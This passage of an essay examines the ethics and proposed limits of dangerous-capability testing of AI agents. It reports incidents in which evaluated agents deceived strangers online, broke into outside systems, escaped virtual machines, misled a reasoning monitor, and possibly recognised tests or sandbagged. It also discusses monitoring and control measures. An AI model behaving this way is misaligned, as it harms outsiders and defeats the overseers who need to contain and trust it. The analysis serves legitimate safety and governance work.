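The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval and gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit called the experiment highly unethical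 and said it would make legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, so other scientists can't properly check the result that members were deceived to produce.

The moderators accepted some research, and told 404 Media that OpenAI had run an acceptable experiment on an offline archive of the forum. The Zurich researchers could reply that an archive can't show whether a living person would change their mind. As with the ferret experiments, that reply works only if the question is narrow.

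### What outsiders can consent to

In both Zurich's experiment and AISI's test, someone argued in good faith with an account that had no person behind it. The Zurich researchers planned the deception and AISI did not. This matters a lot for blame, but probably little to the person deceived. The absence of lasting damage doesn't settle whether the Zurich researchers or AISI wronged anyone.

Researchers who choose their subjects in advance can ask for their consent. If a study requires some deception, they can at least ask people to join a study that may involve it, and explain everything afterwards. AISI could not have asked Demir, because nobody could have known that he would be involved. If evaluators needed permission from everyone an accident might reach, they could never connect anything to a network.

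Most societies let people impose some accidental risks on others without asking each person's permission, on terms set by a public authority. Drivers, for example, need licences and insurance and must obey speed limits. It seems reasonable for AI evaluators to impose small, well-controlled risks on the same basis, but no comparable terms exist for them. AISI is part of the British government and can claim some authority to take risks for the British public, but that claim doesn't extend to Demir, who was a Turkish student living in Texas.

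Testing an agent on the live internet falls between an accident and an experiment on people. AISI did not plan to use anyone as a test subject, but it gave a system with its filters off a hard goal and let it look for ways to reach that goal on a network full of real people. Before July 2026, an evaluator might sincerely have called the result an accident. An evaluator who did the same thing now would be closer to the position of the Zurich researchers.

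### Whether such tests are too dangerous to run

People who already favour restraint have a good argument for stopping such tests. Evaluators test a model to find out what it can do, so they can't know beforehand how strong the containment has to be. They also remove the safeguards that might have caught a mistake. Anthropic says the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The danger to outsiders therefore came partly from the testing method and not only from carelessness.

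The argument is strongest against tests that combine a capable agent, missing safeguards and a route to the outside. It is weak against a biology question set, which gives the model nothing to attack. Even for cyber tests, Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as planned. After an initial scan, METR (2026) had no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its evaluations. That is mildly encouraging, although Anthropic's first scan missed an incident.

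Demir has better grounds than most to want the tests stopped, but his complaint is more about building more capable models than about examining them. He told Reuters that AI can be dangerous and that developers "need to understand it better, rather than improving it further".

AISI defends its test by saying that the agents' behaviour is "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and that it surfaced in a controlled evaluation. The discovery was valuable because AISI says it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and governments that know this can prepare. But AISI ran the test to compare two cyber ranges, not to look for agents that deceive strangers, and it learned of the behaviour from a security alarm. "Controlled" is also too strong a word for an evaluation whose agents spent three days bothering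 people on the internet.

People can learn a great deal from an accident that wasn't worth risking. Evaluators have to justify a test by the knowledge and harm they could reasonably expect from it. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, calls it a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She may well be right, but nobody at OpenAI ran the evaluation to produce a warning.

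A stronger argument AISI could make for testing on the live internet is that a model may behave differently if it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulation of the malicious package episode, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always said first that they were in a simulation, so the result doesn't show what they would do to a real company. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested.

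If sealed tests can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that recognises tests, an evaluator has a reason to want real surroundings. But this reason would justify far too much, because it would also support testing agents on unsuspecting people whenever a simulation was unconvincing, which is the reasoning behind the Zurich experiment. The Zurich researchers got a clear answer to their question, but the live test wasn't decisive. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

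In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between AI safety researchers, who mostly see a failure to give models the right aims, and security professionals, who mostly see companies neglecting basic precautions.

They agree with the security professionals that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they think more capable agents will need better "control", meaning ways of restricting and monitoring an agent's actions whatever its goals. They would put additional money into control before alignment, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

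Their view fits the evidence on prevention well. In all three organisations, stricter limits or a quicker response to alarms would probably have protected the outsiders, however reckless the models were. The view fits less well with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of the company's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness. The monitor accepted the claim that the surroundings were simulated. Control is harder if a model's mistake about what it is doing can also mislead its monitor. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour reliably.

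Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Many evaluators made the same mistake. AISI says its configuration was common practice, so the whole field was partly at fault. An evaluator could follow normal standards and still endanger outsiders.

Much of what went wrong in 2026 is therefore evidence about carelessness. An unchecked connection or an alarm that staff dismissed doesn't show that a careful evaluator would be wrong to run the same test. But the incidents do mean that careful evaluators can no longer treat harm to outsiders as negligible. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, similarly said that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern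 but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

In the invented example from the discussion of value, a test was worth $150 million and carried $40 million of expected harm from theft and spread and $10 million from accidents. If an open internet connection raised the expected harm from accidents to $100 million, the test's net benefit would be only $10 million. If sealing the environment reduced the test's value by a tenth but brought the expected harm from accidents back to $10 million, the net benefit would be $85 million. On these numbers, the evaluator should still run the test but has no good reason to leave the connection open.

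The numbers also don't show who was harmed. Hugging Face and the companies that Anthropic's models attacked had to deal with intrusions for someone else's evaluation, and the evaluators kept most of the information. Liability of the kind that Kapoor and Narayanan propose would make evaluators pay for more of that harm. It would help Demir less, who lost no money and would have trouble assigning a dollar value to being lied to.

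## Proposed limits on how far an evaluation may go

Governments, developers and researchers have proposed limits that apply before or during a test, in addition to liability, which only helps people after a test has gone wrong. Some proposals restrict how capable an evaluator may make a model, what the model can reach, or who may have the results. Others set out who has to approve the test.

### Limits on capability

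Perhaps the most obvious limit is that evaluators should make a model no more dangerous than a realistic adversary could. The closest official wording is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which is for developers of the most advanced models. When testing a model, developers who sign the code must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". A systemic risk scenario is a way the model could contribute to large-scale harm, such as a chemical attack. Developers must also at least match the conditions in which people will use the model, including the tools it will have.

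Both requirements are minimums. Developers also have to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", for example by fine-tuning the model, and the glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. The code therefore supports worst-case testing up to the adversary's level, but these rules set no upper limit, so a developer could make a model far more harmful than any realistic attacker could and still comply.

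Evaluators have good reason to treat the adversary's level as a ceiling as well. An evaluation that goes beyond it measures a danger the public doesn't face, and a thief who stole the altered model would get something they could not have built.

But the ceiling depends on who the adversary is, and developers write their own scenarios. Samwald and colleagues precisely define one kind of attacker for security purposes, a group about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. OpenAI's imagined adversary for gpt-oss also had a seven-figure budget. A hostile state has far more money and skill, so the ceiling excludes very little for an evaluator who has to consider states.

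A stricter limit would forbid evaluators from making any model more capable of harm than the models adversaries can already get. This limit is based on marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one they could download for free. No official text seems to impose it, and it would be hard to defend because it would stop evaluators from removing the safeguards of new frontier models, whose dangers are least known.

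The EU code uses a similar comparison more sensibly, to decide when a developer can skip outside evaluators. The developer may do so if its model scores no higher on short benchmarks than a "safe reference model", and if no known difference between the two would materially raise the risk. A model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can be the reference. The exemption probably wouldn't cover a model with published weights that is compared with an equally capable hosted one, because the code counts the way a model is released as a source of risk.

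The exemption could still fail gradually. Developers may disregard minor increases in capability, which could add up if each model is compared with a slightly weaker predecessor. Wallace and colleagues had the same worry about comparing each open model with the previous one.

Another possible limit is that evaluators may elicit abilities a model already has but may not extend them, because revealing an existing danger creates less danger than adding to it. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to this limit. It warns about sharing methods that elicit more dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't ask anyone to stop developing them.

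Shevlane and colleagues had already found it hard to separate eliciting a model's capabilities from extending them, and the EU code removes the distinction. Its glossary defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance a model's capabilities" so that evaluators can measure everything the model could probably be made to do, a definition that includes training a model to attack.

A limit on training inputs would be easier to check than a limit on the trained model's capabilities. Evaluators could train a model to stop refusing and let it practise harmless tasks, but could not give it hazardous documents or reward it for succeeding at harmful tasks. An auditor could check this by reading the training data and scoring rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss study would have lost very little in biology under this limit, but in cybersecurity the limit would amount to a ban on extra training.

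Finally, a rule could require evaluators to use a harmless proxy task whenever one would answer the question. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson asked the same of virologists. The EU code would allow this, because it lets evaluators support a test's validity by documenting how its conditions differ from the real world.

As with the ferret experiments, evaluators can get around this limit by choosing a question so narrow that no proxy can answer it. But developers usually face a broader decision, such as whether to release a model before improving its filters, and a proxy may well be enough for that. Evaluators should therefore write down the decision that depends on the test before they choose the test.

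### Limits on exposure

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents acted against outsiders in July. On October 1, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber security. AISI now gives agents internet access only when the test justifies it and monitors evaluations while they run, and it has reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It describes these changes as a first phase.

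The rule's weak point is the word "justifies", because AISI's staff also thought they had a good reason for open access in July. The rule would be stronger if evaluators had to explain why a restricted connection or an offline copy of the material would not be enough.

OpenAI's experience suggests that evaluations often don't need live internet access. The company now trains its frontier models without live access, which it says isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It built an "offline world" of stored web pages for agents to browse instead. This is probably nearly as good as the live internet for testing whether an agent can find and use public information, but it is less good for tests in which other people's reactions matter.

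Cutting a model off completely is also difficult. OpenAI had kept a few connections to outside services for purposes such as logging and checking passwords. When it set AI agents to look for ways out, they found weaknesses in almost every one of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget reports that the agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to separate them from the computers they ran on. OpenAI says it has fixed these faults. The search was a good example of attacking a system in order to repair it, but it also showed that an evaluator can wrongly believe an environment is closed.

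Monitoring is meant to detect what the barriers fail to stop. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in a statement that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough", as AISI's July test had shown.

Developers have since chosen different rules for when to intervene. Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape from a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. OpenAI halts the process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

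A fast agent can do a lot in thirty minutes. The malicious package in Anthropic's tests reached real systems in about an hour. Pausing the agent before investigating protects outsiders better, although false alarms will spoil some tests. Blocking works only if the monitor recognises the problem, and one of Anthropic's earlier monitors failed to do so.

Monitoring also requires a lot of computing. OpenAI says its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. With the same overhead, an evaluator with a fixed computing budget could complete about 83 runs instead of 100. That seems reasonable for a cyber test, but a small evaluator may be tempted to skip monitoring.

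Monitoring can also conflict with the independence of outside evaluators. Under the EU code, developers may not store or analyse data from an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's permission, because a developer that knows the test could prepare for it. The evaluator must therefore either let the developer monitor the runs or monitor them itself. A monitor that reports only attempted escapes would probably satisfy both sides.

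The Australian government has given the most direct advice on tests of this kind. On November 12, 2026, it published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers cyber tests in which agents have tools or network access, or in which evaluators have reduced or disabled a model's safeguards. It advises evaluators to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions. They should give the agent as few permissions as possible, with credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. They should not rely only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

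That last piece of advice would have helped Anthropic in its misconfigured tests. The advice on foreseeing misuse is harder to follow, because evaluators often run these tests to find out what a model will do. Short-lived credentials and a working shutdown mechanism are useful even when evaluators fail to foresee the misuse.

### Limits on spread

An evaluator can keep a dangerous model from outsiders by withholding it, as OpenAI did with the retrained gpt-oss, or by deleting it. Neither has become a general rule. The EU code comes closest, with security measures for unreleased model parameters. Under it, developers should keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypt the parameters in storage, and limit who can access them. The code treats versions with few or no safeguards as versions of the same model, so these measures should also cover a helpful-only model.

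Deletion is safer than storage but makes the result harder to check. If OpenAI destroyed its retrained model, no outsider could later test whether better software would have made it more dangerous. Samwald and colleagues want evaluations to be reproducible and suggest, among other measures, securely sharing the evaluation data, code and elicitation techniques with the EU's AI Office. A sensible compromise would be to delete the altered parameters once reviewers have finished with them and store the rest securely, although anyone with the original model and the method could recreate the altered version.

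The methods and test materials may therefore need as much protection as the model. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, written for participants in the training organisation's courses and hackathons, explains how a benchmark can be an information hazard. A benchmark that shows whether models can help with dangerous biology may help developers restrict them, but it may also show malicious people which model to use, and its questions may show them what to ask. BlueDot advises people to consider who would benefit if a dataset or tool became public. If bad actors would, the project needs a plan for controlled access, or perhaps should not exist.

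BlueDot also warns about the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many people can each take a risky step alone. If 24 groups decide against publishing a hazardous benchmark and a 25th publishes it, the restraint of the other 24 achieves nothing. If each of the 25 independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 per cent. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to ask others before publishing, and to take seriously the fact that nobody else has published something similar.

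Secrecy also has drawbacks. Song and colleagues think a company or country that finds criminals could widely misuse a new system may want to warn others so that those others can reduce the risk. They distinguish this from sharing the methods used to elicit the dangerous capability. The distinction works well when a warning is useful without the method, as it was in Microsoft's DNA study once the patches were in place, but poorly when defenders need the details to make a repair, which is also when the details are most useful to an attacker.

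The case for secrecy is stronger for benchmarks because secrecy also protects the measurement. Song and colleagues want evaluation materials kept secure so that developers can't tailor their models to them. Keeping biology questions private therefore makes a test safer and more accurate. But it also makes it harder for critics to notice that the test is too easy or that its answer key is wrong, so some trusted outsiders have to see the questions.

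Giving outside evaluators access to a model creates another way for it to leak. In a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert found that outside evaluators' access to new models varied enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, with no common framework, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Song and colleagues would like evaluations in which the evaluator never gets the parameters and the developer never learns the exact test. This would limit both theft and cheating, but it doesn't suit evaluators who need to retrain the model, unless the developer lets them do so on its own machines.

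### Limits on authority

The people who run a test usually want to run it, which is a reason to have someone else approve it. Two of the examples discussed earlier require this. An independent panel reviews American biology projects that might be dangerous, and a British minister will be able to authorise testers of abuse imagery. Nothing comparable exists for offensive evaluations of AI models in general.

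The EU code requires many developers to have independent evaluators examine their models, but those evaluators don't decide whether the developer's own tests are safe enough to begin. The requirement lapses if the developer looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't appoint any. The developer must then take the added uncertainty into account when it judges the risk.

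OpenAI has set up an internal version of prior review. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches the public. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. If developers had to make a safety case before high-risk training, they would have to explain why the containment was good enough, and a reviewer could look for gaps.

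To make a safety case for testing a new model, the developer must show that the containment will hold, which requires knowing what the model can do. But the developer learns what it can do by testing it. One way around this problem is to proceed in steps. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller training runs and evaluations to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This approach is sensible, but it fails if the larger model gains an ability that the smaller ones showed no sign of.

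OpenAI's reviewers also work for the company or sit on the board of its parent foundation. According to the November statement, decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee, so it is unclear when that review is required. However good the reviewers are, they would be deciding whether to delay products the company depends on.

Governments have not yet set limits on how far an evaluation may go. The Trump administration had settled the details of voluntary cybersecurity tests by the end of August, according to CNA. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards CAISI, the American testing body, would use for its voluntary evaluations, and that the administration was also considering mandatory government reviews of all new models. Both schemes concern what a model can do, and neither appears to require a developer to get permission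 before training a model to attack.

Britain's AISI has more experience but little power over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. That would make it awkward for AISI to forbid a company's tests. AISI also runs offensive tests, which somebody else would need to review.

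Some proposals cover faults discovered after a test. A commentary in SC Media recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the internet access it allowed and the safeguards that were on. If an evaluator later finds a serious fault, it should tell every customer whose tests used the faulty set-up, even if another customer's test revealed the fault. Customers could also ask the evaluator to check their past runs.

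The faulty scenario that several of Irregular's customers shared shows why this would be useful. But an evaluation company's customers are mostly developers, and the people who most need a warning are the outsiders whose systems an agent has entered, often without their noticing. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. A duty to tell outsiders should therefore come before any duty to tell customers.

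Evaluators can't fulfil such a duty if the records are gone, so it can conflict with the advice to delete hazardous material. They can do both if they keep a log of what an agent connected to, which gives little help to an attacker, and delete the model and its most dangerous outputs.

### Which limits are binding

Hardly any of these limits are law. The EU's AI Act is binding, but the code is a voluntary tool for complying with it, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Developers may comply in other ways, and following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance. The code's elicitation rules also set a minimum, so the strongest legal pressure on developers is to push their models harder. The pressure to hold back comes from the code's security rules.

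General laws set some outer limits. The ban on possessing abuse imagery applies to evaluators until ministers exempt them. The American policy on dangerous gain-of-function research would stop a federally funded project from making a more dangerous pathogen to check a design produced by a model, though neither rule covers much about the model itself.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their limits on exposure voluntarily and can relax them, as Anthropic relaxed its pledge to pause development. OpenAI has said that it will allow broader internet access in training once its safeguards are good enough. The Australian document is guidance, and the American tests are voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" but hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal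 standards.

The remaining limits are only proposals or advice. They include the ban on extending a model's abilities, the rule against going beyond what is already available, a general rule on deletion, independent approval before a test, and SC Media's contract terms. The contract terms would be the easiest to put into practice because they would bind any evaluator that signed them, and a large developer could require them in its next contract without waiting for legislation.

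### Three tests compared

The limits impose very different requirements on different evaluations. The table shows how they apply to a set of biology questions, a helpful-only model attacking a simulated network with no outside connection, and training a model to get better at attacking.

| Limit | Biology questions | Helpful-only model on a closed range | Training a model to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
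| Stay within a realistic adversary's reach | Easily met | Met if attackers could also get past the safeguards | Depends on the methods and budget |
| Elicit but do not extend | Met | Met | Broken by design |
| Use a harmless proxy | The questions are a proxy | The range is a proxy while it stays closed | Hardly any harmless practice exists |
| Limit exposure | Little to do if the model has no tools | Check every connection and monitor live | The same, over many more attempts |
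| Limit spread | Keep questions and answers private | Guard the model and remove spare copies | Guard or delete the model, its training data and the method |
| Require approval | Ordinary internal approval | Someone outside the testing team | Independent review beforehand |

The biology questions need little supervision, and a long approval process for them would mostly waste time. Their main danger is the answer key. If the evaluator uses a helpful-only model to answer them, the model's answers may also be hazardous and need the same protection as the key.

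Good precautions make the most difference in a closed range, because the evaluator creates no new ability and the main dangers are that the model escapes or someone steals it. A developer that already keeps a helpful-only version can test it on its own secure computers without sending a copy anywhere. The approval should lapse with each new model, which may be able to escape a range that contained the previous one.

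Training a model to attack breaks or strains nearly every limit on capability. It also creates more chances for something to go wrong than a test does, because reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks many times. Break-ins occurred in about one in 23,500 runs of Anthropic's tests, and at that rate half a million training attempts would produce about 21 break-ins. The rate came from a faulty set-up and wouldn't apply to a well-isolated one, but it shows how a small fault can matter more in training. OpenAI paused its work after a September incident during training, in which an agent in a supposedly closed environment reached an outside chatbot.

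The argument for building the worst version first could still justify such training before an open-weight release. It is much weaker for a hosted model whose weights stay secret, because the developer can learn most of what it needs from the helpful-only version and assume that someone with the weights could do somewhat better.

### Whether limits hide danger

A serious objection to these limits is that a limited test finds less than an unlimited one, so any limit may hide a danger that an adversary will later find. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a successful test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and limits reduce that bound. The EU code tells developers to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" for the same reason. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could also use safety as an excuse for a weak test.

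The objection doesn't apply equally to every limit. Keeping records, guarding the altered model, deleting it afterwards and telling victims about faults have no effect on the score. Monitoring affects the score only if it stops a run or uses up part of the budget. Cutting off internet access may lower the score a little, and OpenAI considers access unnecessary for most evaluations. Limits on capability, especially a ban on extra training, lower the score most.

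The earlier example of a failed attempt shows roughly how large such a loss could be. There, a test that would reveal a real danger nine times in ten left about a 2.4 per cent chance of danger when it found nothing. If limits reduce the test's success to eight times in ten, the remaining chance doubles to about 4.8 per cent, which is a large increase if the harm would be a catastrophe.

But a developer can treat the two clean results differently by requiring a lower score before release when the test was limited. It can estimate how much lower by running both versions of the test on older models that adversaries already have. The nine points that browsing and extra biology training added to gpt-oss's score on the long-form questions are a starting point, but the developer would need to check the margin regularly on newer models.

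Evaluators can also reduce the loss by starting with a limited test and going further only if it finds nothing. If the limited test shows that a model is too dangerous to release, nobody needs to build a more dangerous version. Evaluators would then stop earliest with the most capable models, whose altered versions would do the most damage if they escaped, and take the riskier steps mostly with models that have so far seemed weak.

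The weakness of this approach is that a model may be more capable than it seems. The EU code tells developers to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Such a model would pass the limited test and go on to the riskier one, where it might be much more capable than expected. A clean result should therefore never be a reason to relax the limits on exposure. An evaluator who trains a seemingly harmless model to attack should contain it as if the first test had been wrong.
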